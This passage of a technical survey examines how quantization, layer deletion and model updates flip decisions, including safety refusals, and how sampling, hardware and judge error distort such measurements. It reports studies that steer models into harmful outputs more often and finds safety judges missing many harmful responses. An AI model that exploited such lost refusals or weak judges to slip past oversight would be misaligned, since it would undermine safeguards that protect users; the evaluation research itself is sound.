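This works only for subgroups in the collection. If the risk also depends on the time of day and the collection ignores it, two multicalibrated filters can still disagree. A developer can't include every possible subgroup, because that would require almost perfect predictions, which no model can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit the collection to fairly large groups that a simple rule can identify from the data.

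#### Using the disagreement to improve both models

Because multicalibrated models can still conflict, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the conflicts themselves to correct the models. For the two filters, the method works like this:

1. Take the requests that the quantity filter rates at 0.65 and the account filter at 0.35. Half of them turn out to be malicious, so both filters are wrong about this group.
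2. Change both predictions for the group to 0.5.
3. Do the same for the requests that only the account filter rates at 0.65.

The filters now agree on every request, and their average squared error is lower. Roth and colleagues prove that such corrections always lead to agreement on almost all cases after a limited number of rounds, because each round makes at least one model more accurate. Equally accurate models can therefore keep disagreeing widely only if developers don't make these corrections, for example because they consider only one type of model.

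The corrected filters can agree on a prediction that is wrong. Both still output 0.35 for requests with neither feature, whose real risk is 0.2. The method also doesn't guarantee that the filters will make the same decision. With limited data, one might output 0.49 for a contested request and the other 0.51, so at a cut-off of 0.5 only the second would block it.

Some cases also remain in dispute. Roth and colleagues imagine a person, Kasey, among the 1% on whom two models still disagree. Kasey's true risk is unknown, but because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to experts or use the more favourable prediction.

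### Calibration for a given decision

A different proposal is based on how people use predictions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that if a model is calibrated, the best policy for someone who sees only its output is to act as though the probabilities were correct. But when there are many possible outcomes, such as dozens of skin diseases, checking that all the probabilities are calibrated can take an impractical amount of data.

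Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore require only that predictions are reliable for a chosen set of decisions. Each decision has a loss function, which specifies how costly each mistake is. Their standard, *decision calibration*, gives two guarantees:

- **No regret:** acting on the predictions according to one's own loss function costs no more, on average, than following the rule for any other loss function in the set.
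- **Accurate loss estimation:** the average loss that a user calculates from the predictions equals the average loss that actually follows.

Zhao and colleagues warn that these guarantees concern the average over a population, not individual decisions. For example, the two filters both satisfy decision calibration for every loss function. If each mistake counts as a loss of one unit, both correctly predict an average loss of 0.35 per request, although they block different requests.

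Neither standard can determine what happens in a single case. An event with a perfectly estimated probability of 0.5 may or may not happen, and a patient with a correctly estimated risk of 5% may still have a heart attack.

### When calibration fails but decisions survive

Calibration can also deteriorate while almost every decision stays the same. Khan and Tiwari compressed Laya, a 28-layer model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named answers. When they deleted its last six layers, only 11 of 1,221 decisions (0.9%) changed on items with the same kinds of questions and answer options as the training data. But on a slightly larger test set that also included one new set of options, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.9% to 39.2%.

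The shortened model still ranked the questions by confidence almost as well as before, but the probabilities it gave to the options were much closer together. With seven layers removed, its average confidence was 35%, compared with 92% for the original.

The researchers repaired this by dividing all of the model's scores by a single number, the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature below 1 moves the probabilities further apart without changing their order, so the top answer stays the same. A temperature of about 0.24, fitted on labelled items, reduced the ECE to 2.8%. Fitting the temperature to match the original model's probabilities, without any labels, reduced it to 3.6%. The repair failed when they deleted twelve layers, because many of the model's decisions had changed.

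Whether the original damage matters depends on how an operator uses the model. An operator who always takes the top answer would notice almost no difference. But an operator who sends every answer with less than 50% confidence to a person would send far more cases for review with the uncorrected model.

Calibration error can also stay almost the same while individual decisions change. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits, with one rounding scale per output channel, 9.6% of decisions changed, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose by only 0.46 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

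#### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

All of these changes flipped more decisions on unfamiliar material. Khan and Tiwari tested the same compressed models on 800 public benchmark questions, which differed from the training data in topic, style and task.

| Change to the model | Flips on familiar items | Flips on public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers (bfloat16) | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit weights, one scale per 32 weights | 1.3% | 5.9% |
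| 4-bit weights, one scale per 32 weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| 4-bit weights, one scale per channel | 8.9% | 36.5% |
| Last six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| Last eight layers deleted | 2.5% | 24.2% |

In all 35 settings that changed any familiar decisions, the flip rate was at least as high on the public benchmarks as on the familiar decisions. Laya answered only 37% of the benchmark questions correctly and often gave two options nearly equal scores. Many flips also offset each other in the accuracy figure. Of the 171 answers that changed with the finer 4-bit rounding, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right.

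Deleting six layers flipped 9.1% of the model's decisions on these questions but improved its calibration. The original model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 57%. Deleting the layers made its probabilities less extreme, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 20.0% to 7.5%. A developer who looked only at calibration would have preferred the shortened model.

Total variation erred in the opposite direction, overstating how many decisions changed. Deleting six layers produced an average total variation of 0.44. At Felicio's usual ratio, about 44% of decisions would have changed, but fewer than 1% did. Across the versions with deleted layers, the median was 0.07 flips per unit of total variation on familiar items, because deletion mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its preferred answer.

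These results come from one small type of model, and language models wrote and labelled the familiar items. Removing six layers also affected models differently, changing 3.7% of Laya's decisions across all the test items but 21.4% of those of a similar model built on a different 22-layer network.

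## Which decisions flip after compression or retraining

Compression flips more decisions on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, probably because the original model is often close to a tie on the unfamiliar ones. For Khan and Tiwari's model Laya, the median decision margin (the difference in log-probability between the preferred answer and the runner-up) was 5.7 on their familiar items, so the preferred answer was typically about 300 times as likely as the runner-up. On the public benchmarks the median was 0.7, which makes the preferred answer about twice as likely. The margin was below 1 on 4% of the familiar items and 59% of the benchmark questions.

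### Why near ties flip first

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and compression adds normally distributed noise with mean zero to its margin. A decision flips when the noise pushes the margin below zero, so the chance of a flip depends on the margin divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows the expected number of flips among 1,000 invented prompts.

| Margin | Probability of the preferred decision | Prompts | Flips if the noise is 0.5 | Flips if the noise is 1 |
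|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 100 | 42 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 100 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 73% | 100 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 700 | 0 | 16 |
| **All** | | **1,000** | **60** | **109** |

With the weaker noise, 70% of the flips come from the 100 prompts nearest a tie. Doubling the noise adds few flips among these prompts because their decisions already flip almost half the time, so most of the extra flips come from prompts with larger margins. Mild compression should therefore flip mainly uncertain decisions, and severe compression should also flip confident ones.

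Measurements fit the first prediction well. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers about 200,000 token choices by LLaDA and Dream, two language models that fill in several tokens of a text at once. When weights and intermediate values were reduced to 4 bits, 47% of LLaDA's choices and 51% of Dream's flipped among those with a margin below 0.1. A normal curve fitted to the data differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for LLaDA and 0.8 for Dream.

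Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found the same concentration in two models that choose among given answers. Questions on which the original model was less than 70% confident made up 16.3% of the test for the first model, Clef-flash, and 17.7% for the second, which has 27 billion parameters. Most of the flips were on those questions:

| Format | Clef-flash: share of flips below 70% confidence | 27-billion model: share of flips below 70% confidence |
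|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 100% | 99% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 98% | 97% |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 90% | 89% |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 86% | 79% |

At 4 bits, some answers flipped at every confidence level. Among questions each model had answered with at least 90% confidence, NVFP4 flipped 11 of 18,125 answers for Clef-flash and 28 of 19,233 for the larger model.

Dutta and colleagues gave an early version of the margin account in 2024 to explain why wrong answers change more often than right ones. In their tests of Yi-34B, a chat model, one 8-bit method changed 1.6% of the right answers and 7.8% of the wrong ones. A more damaging 8-bit method changed 36.4% and 55.2%. Wrong answers still changed more often, but the ratio fell from almost 5 to about 1.5.

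*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports a similar limit for software that converts models to run on phones and other devices. In image classifiers, the 8-bit conversions that preserved accuracy flipped 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions. For one of them, 84% of the flips were among the tenth of images with the smallest margins. But some conversions broke the model and flipped a large share of decisions, including confident ones. The researchers had predicted that any two conversions would flip the same inputs at least three times as often as chance. The broken conversions refuted this, because when a conversion flips most decisions, its flips can't overlap with another's much more than chance.

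### How compression changes the margin itself

The example with 1,000 prompts assumes that compression leaves the margin unchanged on average. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization also shrinks it. As Khan and Tiwari summarise their account, the margin after quantization is roughly a linear function of the margin before:

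new margin ≈ *c* × old margin + *b*

The factor *c* is usually below one, and the fit predicts the flip rates of 16 language models.

Shrinking a margin does not flip the decision by itself, but it allows a smaller disturbance to flip it. If *c* is 0.8 and *b* is zero, a margin of 1 becomes 0.8 and the decision stays the same. With noise of 0.5, however, the chance of a flip rises from 2.3% to 5.5%.

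*HiFA4* (2026) shows such shrinkage in a language model whose attention step, which relates the tokens of a text to one another, runs at 4 bits. The researchers looked only at questions that the original and two 4-bit versions all answered correctly, so accuracy could not reveal any difference between them. The simpler 4-bit version still had noticeably smaller margins than the original.

In Laya, however, rounding mostly lowered margins by a constant amount. Khan and Tiwari fitted the line on half of their 1,494 synthetic items and used it to predict the flip rate on the other half. The table gives five of their results. Noise is the standard deviation of the margins around the fitted line.

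| Change to Laya | *c* | *b* | Noise | Observed flips | Predicted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 3-bit weights | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Last four layers deleted | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Last eight layers deleted | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 | 2.4% | 11.6% |

With 4-bit weights, the line maps a margin of 1 to 0.58. Given noise of 1.30, about a third of decisions with that margin should flip. A margin of 5 becomes 4.62, so only about one in 5,000 of those decisions should flip. The predictions for rounding had a median error of at most 1.3 percentage points, although they were too low for most bit widths.

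The same method failed when layers were deleted. Removing eight layers reduced a typical margin from 5.7 to about 0.45, yet it flipped only 2.4% of decisions, a fifth of the predicted number. Khan and Tiwari think that deleting layers rescales the scores in a way that a single line can't describe. Decisions with small original margins were still the most likely to flip, so the order of the margins was more useful than the fitted line.

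The margin account also suggests which new decision a compressed model will make. If noise reverses a near tie, the model usually switches to the option that was in second place. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes this pattern in AI agents that call software tools. Quantization mostly made the original models' occasional failures more frequent. The failure patterns of the original and quantized models had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. The original model's occasional mistakes are therefore a good guide to what developers should look for in the compressed one.

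These measurements concern tokens or answers to set questions. Xu and colleagues extend the account to refusals, but they use an idealised argument instead of measured margins. If only a few layers determine whether a model refuses, its refusal margins lie close together, and a little extra noise can reverse many refusals at once. If many layers contribute, the margins are more spread out, and the model loses refusals gradually. The argument assumes that layers contribute independently, which may not be true in real models.

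### Why retraining can flip confident decisions

Compression alters a model's existing weights, while retraining from scratch produces new ones, which may be very different even if the data and the design stay the same. That is why the two equally accurate image classifiers that Yan and colleagues compared could disagree on a tenth of the images. The old model's margin on an example measures how much its weights can change before its decision flips, but it doesn't limit what a newly trained model will decide.

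Yan and colleagues measure the *negative flip rate*, the share of all examples that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They found that even large improvements in accuracy don't eliminate these flips. When they replaced AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images still went from being classified correctly to incorrectly.

Fine-tuning is closer to compression in that it usually starts from the existing weights. But it changes the model in a chosen direction, and enough training can reverse even a decision with a large margin.

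*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tests how well the old model's confidence predicts negative flips after a version update. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu ranked the questions that each old model had answered correctly by how confident the model was. Each score below is the chance that the old model was less confident on a randomly chosen question that flipped than on a randomly chosen one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

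| Update | Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Easier mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2 → Qwen2.5 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 1.1 → Gemma 2 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 3 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

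For the first five updates, low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on programs. The programming scores are imprecise because each of these updates produced only 10 to 17 negative flips on that test. The researchers suggest that confidence works better when an answer is a single choice, because a model can write a program fluently and with high confidence throughout, yet make one mistake that causes it to fail. The study didn't test refusals followed by long explanations, which may differ from both cases.

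On the exam questions, the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 reversed the relationship, and the answers that flipped tended to be those Llama 2 had given with more confidence. This result is less precise because Llama 3 was a much stronger model and Llama 2 had answered few questions correctly. Still, it shows that a tester can't assume confident decisions will stay the same after a large update.

Some kinds of retraining flip decisions mostly in one direction. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) compares a model before and after a stage of safety training. On 8,139 ambiguous questions from a bias test, the number of stereotyped answers fell from 1,397 to 535. Safety training removed 827 stereotyped answers and added only 11 on questions where the earlier version had declined to choose. But the later version answered far fewer questions, so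 stereotyped answers made up a larger share of the answers it did give. Someone who looked only at that share would have concluded that safety training increased the bias.

### Methods that reduce negative flips

Developers can train the new model to copy the old one, but ordinary copying also preserves the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore proposed *focal distillation*, which adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

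penalty = Σ (*α* + *β* × [1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0]) × distance between the two models' scores

If *α* is 1 and *β* is 5, for example, the penalty for differing from the old model is six times as large on an image the old model got right as on one it got wrong. The new model is therefore penalized less for correcting an old mistake than for introducing a new one.

To test the method, the researchers retrained a small image classifier with the same design and data. The old model had an error rate of 30.2% in every row except the last, where the old and new models were each a group of models that average their predictions.

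| Training method | Error rate of the new model | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| More weight on images the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Groups of models | 26.0% | 1.7% |

If the old and new models' errors had been unrelated, the negative flip rate would have been about 21%. Focal distillation reduced the rate to about a ninth of that, with almost no loss of accuracy. The groups did even better but needed about 16 times as many parameters. Simply giving more weight to the images the old model got right was unreliable. On a second dataset, of plants and animals, it raised the negative flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1%, while focal distillation lowered it to 2.7%.

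Later work offers other remedies:

- **Averaging weights:** Schumann and colleagues (2024) combine the old and new weights to keep the improvements while reducing negative flips, as *RAGFlip* (2026) recounts.
- **A compatibility adapter:** Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) train a small added component that makes a new language model more consistent with the old one, according to Sheng and Lu.
- **A limit during training:** Xie and colleagues (2021) treat the negative flip rate as something that training must keep below a chosen value, and then approximate this with distillation, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains.
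- **Protecting margins:** Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, address image classifiers that gain new categories with each update. New categories crowd the existing ones and reduce the margins between them, so the training method tries to preserve those margins.

An operator can also keep the old model and send it the requests most likely to flip. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. On one mathematics test, choosing requests by the new model's confidence identified 40% of the negative flips. But the old model also gets some of these requests wrong that the new one would have gotten right. Of the three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems.

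These methods mostly preserve correct answers. To use focal distillation for refusals, a developer would first have to decide which of the old model's refusals were acceptable. Otherwise, the new model would learn to repeat the unnecessary ones.

### Groups and kinds of question that change most

Near ties are more common when a question asks for a score, because neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4 out of 5, often have similar probabilities. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three models with their 8-bit versions on 307,900 decisions. Each model agreed with its 8-bit version on about 99% of all decisions, but on only 96.6 to 97.1% of questions that asked for a score.

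Different quantization methods also tend to cause large errors on the same texts. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on text from the web and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. The paper measured how well the models predicted the text, so it doesn't directly show that the same decisions flip. But it suggests that switching to another method at the same size may not reduce the errors on the texts most affected.

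It is less clear whether compression harms some groups of people more than others. In 2020, Hooker and colleagues reported that compressed networks made disproportionately more errors on underrepresented groups. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers have found that moderate quantization sometimes makes models fairer. Their own tests of three language models with 11 compression methods showed that opposite changes in different groups can cancel out.

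One of their tests, WinoBias, measures whether a model prefers gender stereotypes about occupations. When they compressed Llama 3.1 to 3 bits with one method, its preference for stereotypes rose by about 6 percentage points on the examples about men and fell by about 4 on those about women. The overall score hardly moved. Deleting about 15% of the model's layers raised the preference by about 7 points on the examples about men and lowered it by about 9 on those about women.

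The score for a single occupation can change much more than the overall score. After one form of pruning, Llama's preference for the stereotype about secretaries fell by 53 points, while the overall score fell by 2. The estimate for secretaries is imprecise because the test has few examples for each occupation, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a fall of 78. The researchers also picked out the most extreme groups, so chance probably accounts for part of the difference.

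These changes don't consistently make models more biased. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* reports that only 11.4% of the changes in average bias scores remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Overall, the tests were equally likely to show more bias or less.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues also tested whether compressed models lose obscure facts first. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular subjects, Llama lost a smaller share of its right answers about the least popular subjects. Deleting about 5% of its layers turned 19% of those answers wrong, compared with 38 to 40% for more popular subjects. The compressed model still got more answers right about popular subjects because the original had started with far more right answers about them. The order was less consistent on a second dataset.

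A compressed model's confidence may not reveal that an answer has changed from right to wrong. After mild or moderate compression, the median confidence in newly wrong answers was still about 40 to 60%, even after recalibration. The original model's margin can be more useful for finding likely flips, and the developer can calculate it before compressing the model.

### Choosing prompts by margin

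A developer can calculate margins on a sample of real prompts and test the compressed model most heavily on those near a tie. When refusals are written as free text, a prompt that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers is also near a tie. Focusing on these prompts finds flips efficiently but exaggerates how common they are. In the invented example with the weaker noise, 42% of the prompts nearest a tie flip, compared with 6% of all prompts. The developer should therefore report the results for these prompts separately or weight them by how often such prompts occur in real use.

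The test also needs prompts with large margins, especially after retraining. Even after quantization, rare flips add up when a model makes many decisions. At the rate Blagojevich and Sunderland measured for the larger model in NVFP4, a million confident decisions would include about 1,500 flips.

A small margin means the model is uncertain, but the decision may still be important. If a request for an insult and a request for help with a nerve agent both have a margin of 0.1, the same noise is equally likely to flip either decision.

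The more dangerous request can deserve more attention even when its margin is larger. Suppose a lost refusal on the nerve agent request does 1,000 times as much harm as one on the insult. The insult has a margin of 0.1 and a 42% chance of flipping, while the nerve agent request has a margin of 1 and a 2.3% chance. The expected harm from the nerve agent request is then more than 50 times as high. A developer who tested only requests near a tie would miss this risk, and one who excused every flip near a tie would accept a lost refusal on the nerve agent request if that request had the small margin.

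## Separating real flips from sampling, hardware and grading noise

It is worth checking that a flip is real before weighing how much it matters. If the same model runs twice on the same prompts, some decisions will differ. Random sampling may change the model's words, the server may add numbers in a different order, or the judge may label two similar responses differently. This noise adds about as many refusals as it removes, so the refusal rate stays about the same, as it does when real flips cancel out.

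### How many flips an unchanged model produces

Suppose a model has probability *p* of complying with a request each time someone asks. The probability that one of two responses complies and the other refuses is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% at *p* = 0.1 and 50% at *p* = 0.5.

The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge errs independently on 3% of responses, it gives different labels to two responses that should get the same one with probability 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. Over 1,000 prompts on which no decision changed, that produces about 58 apparent flips, almost as many as the 60 in the invented example. False flips matter most when real ones are rare. If 1% of decisions really change, the judge's labels flip on 6.7% of prompts, and only about one in seven of those flips is real.

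Now let the changed model comply with probability *q*. Single responses from the two models disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), and this number is a poor guide to the difference between *p* and *q*. When the reference model complies half the time, the two models disagree half the time whatever the changed model does. The developer can get around this by also comparing each model with itself:

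excess = disagreement between the models − average disagreement of each model with itself = (*p* − *q*)²

| Chance of compliance | Models disagree | Reference disagrees with itself | Changed model disagrees with itself | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.1 | 18% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 26% | 18% | 32% | 1% |
| 0.5 → 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 18% | 16% |
| 0.6 → 0.9 | 42% | 48% | 18% | 9% |

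In the last row, the models' decisions differ from each other less often than the reference model's own decisions differ between runs, even though the chance of compliance rose by 30 percentage points. A developer who reran only the reference model would conclude that nothing had changed.

The excess is also small when a prompt's chance of compliance changes only slightly. Even a doubling from 10% to 20% adds only one percentage point. For a model that samples its answers, the comparison should therefore be between each prompt's probabilities of compliance. A flip between two single responses is only weak evidence that the probability changed.

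### Estimating the probability of compliance

A model that refuses a request once often has a small chance of complying when asked again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always took its most probable token, it gave harmful responses to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

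Counts like these depend heavily on the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response on 63% of requests even if every response were harmless. The low count for Olmo suggests that the judge's false-flag rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's responses.

Estimating a probability for a single prompt takes many samples. If a model refuses twenty times in twenty tries, its chance of complying could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% probability from a 20% one, a developer needs around 200 responses from each model. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it writes harmful responses more often, then weight each response to correct for this. A response that is 100 times as likely in the altered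 model as in the original counts as a hundredth of a response. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Sampling a few answers per prompt can greatly reduce the noise in comparisons across a whole test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates *prediction noise*, which comes from different answers to the same question, from *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise was usually larger when Wang compared models question by question, and averaging repeated answers reduces it. On a test of 164 programming problems, a model that solves about half needs a lead of roughly 11 points to count as significantly better than another if the developer compares only their average scores. Comparing the models' answers question by question lowers this to 8 points, and first averaging repeated answers to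 each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. A reviewer who cares only about one fixed list of requests can ignore data noise, because the list is not a sample from a larger set.

### Refusals under 20 sampling settings

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted December 2025, revised October 2026) measured how much refusals vary. It gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature 0 turns off random sampling, and temperature 1 samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities. A language model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

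| Model | Labels vary over 5 runs at temperature 0 | Labels vary over 5 runs at temperature 1 | Labels vary over all 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Larsen counts a prompt toward these percentages if even one of its labels differs from the rest, so they rise with the number of tries and are not flip rates in the usual sense. A prompt with a steady 5% chance of compliance would show mixed labels in 64% of tests with 20 tries, although two responses to it would disagree only 9.5% of the time.

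Using three labels also inflates the share of prompts with mixed labels, which averaged 24.9%. The share falls to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Much of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text. In the detailed analysis of Llama 3.1, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable.

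Larsen also used the Llama 3.1 responses to work out how many samples give a reliable label. The table shows how often the majority label from a small sample matches the majority label from all five runs at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One sample | Three samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

When responses from all temperatures were pooled, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases, three responses in 95.1% and ten in 97.8%. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because the smaller sets are drawn from the same 20 responses. A majority label can also hide a serious risk, since a prompt that the model answers in 8 of 20 tries still counts as refused.

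The judge is the study's main weakness. A second judge model labelled the responses of two of the tested models and matched the first judge's labels on 89.1% of them. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the variation this removed may be real, since judges tend to disagree on borderline responses. The first judge also labelled identical text inconsistently. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave identical text in all five runs on 154 prompts, but the judge's labels still varied on nine of them. At least nine of that model's 81 apparent flips at that temperature therefore came from the judge alone. Running the judge at temperature 0 and reusing its label whenever the text is identical would remove most errors of this kind.

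### What judges get wrong

An error rate of 3% is realistic for some judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models gave under an automated attack. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the responses as harmful. The table compares four of the judges with those labels.

| Judge | Harmful responses missed (of 48) | Harmless responses flagged (of 992) | Overall error |
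|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 2.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 2.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 7.7% |

An overall error rate can hide how often a classifier misses harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier was wrong on only 2.6% of responses, but it missed 44% of the harmful ones, so it would miss many harmful flips. Another annotator might have labeled some responses differently, especially on fake news, where the criterion required a plausible harmful consequence.

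Statisticians have a standard correction for an average that a faulty judge has measured, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of compliant responses it labels correctly, and its *specificity* is the share of refusals it labels correctly. Both can be estimated from a human-labelled sample. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity reports compliance on 6.4% of prompts, the corrected rate is (0.064 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.044 / 0.88, or 5%. The denominator is Youden's J for the judge, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

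The correction doesn't identify which prompts flipped. Reusing one labelled sample for both models also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on each. That assumption failed for the HarmBench classifier, which missed 16 of 26 harmful responses from Llama 3 but only 5 of 22 from Llama 2. If compression changes how a model words its refusals, as it did in some of the versions Kadadekar tested, a judge's labels could flip where only the wording changed.

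Judges may do much worse on prompts designed to defeat safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified labels from adversarial tests and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance.

### Why responses change at temperature 0

A model can respond differently to the same request even with random sampling turned off. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which yields 0, while doing the subtraction first yields 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The possible next tokens can therefore get slightly different scores when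 the server is busy than when it is quiet. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one, which can change the rest of the response.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12 to 58% of responses were identical character for character across repeated runs without random sampling. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped, but flips in opposite directions almost cancelled out.

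Other conditions matter too:

- **Hardware:** *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics cards can change responses as well as the batch size. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because an early difference can alter a long chain of thought.
- **Earlier requests:** Servers often save work by reusing stored results for a prompt's opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces differences between runs to this store, and turning off the reuse removed them. Compression made the problem worse.
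- **Padding:** Servers fill short texts with blanks so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, found that this changed about one in five labels in classifiers built on GPT-2, because the blanks shifted the position number of every real word.

The padding effect is a fault that a developer can fix, and it flipped both confident and doubtful decisions. Changes that affected only the arithmetic flipped labels only when the top two options were nearly tied. When Kasa and colleagues repeated a request under identical conditions, the scores matched to the last bit.

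### The noise floor of a compressed model

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* compares these effects with those of compression. The *noise floor* is the rate at which decisions flip when nothing that should matter has changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured it, mostly in October 2026, on 2,400 decisions from 12 public tests, using the same two models whose uncertain answers flipped first. The table below gives the number of flips out of 2,400. The program running the model was either vLLM or llama.cpp, except where the table compares programs.

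| What changed | Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) | Clef (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, 8-bit (FP8) | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20 | 22 |
| Different program, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| **8-bit quantization** | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
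| **4-bit quantization** | 139 | 84 to 136 |

Noise changed 0 to 0.92% of decisions, while 4-bit quantization changed 3.5 to 5.8%, which is too much for noise to explain. Most 8-bit effects also exceeded the noise floor, although the researchers had predicted they would not.

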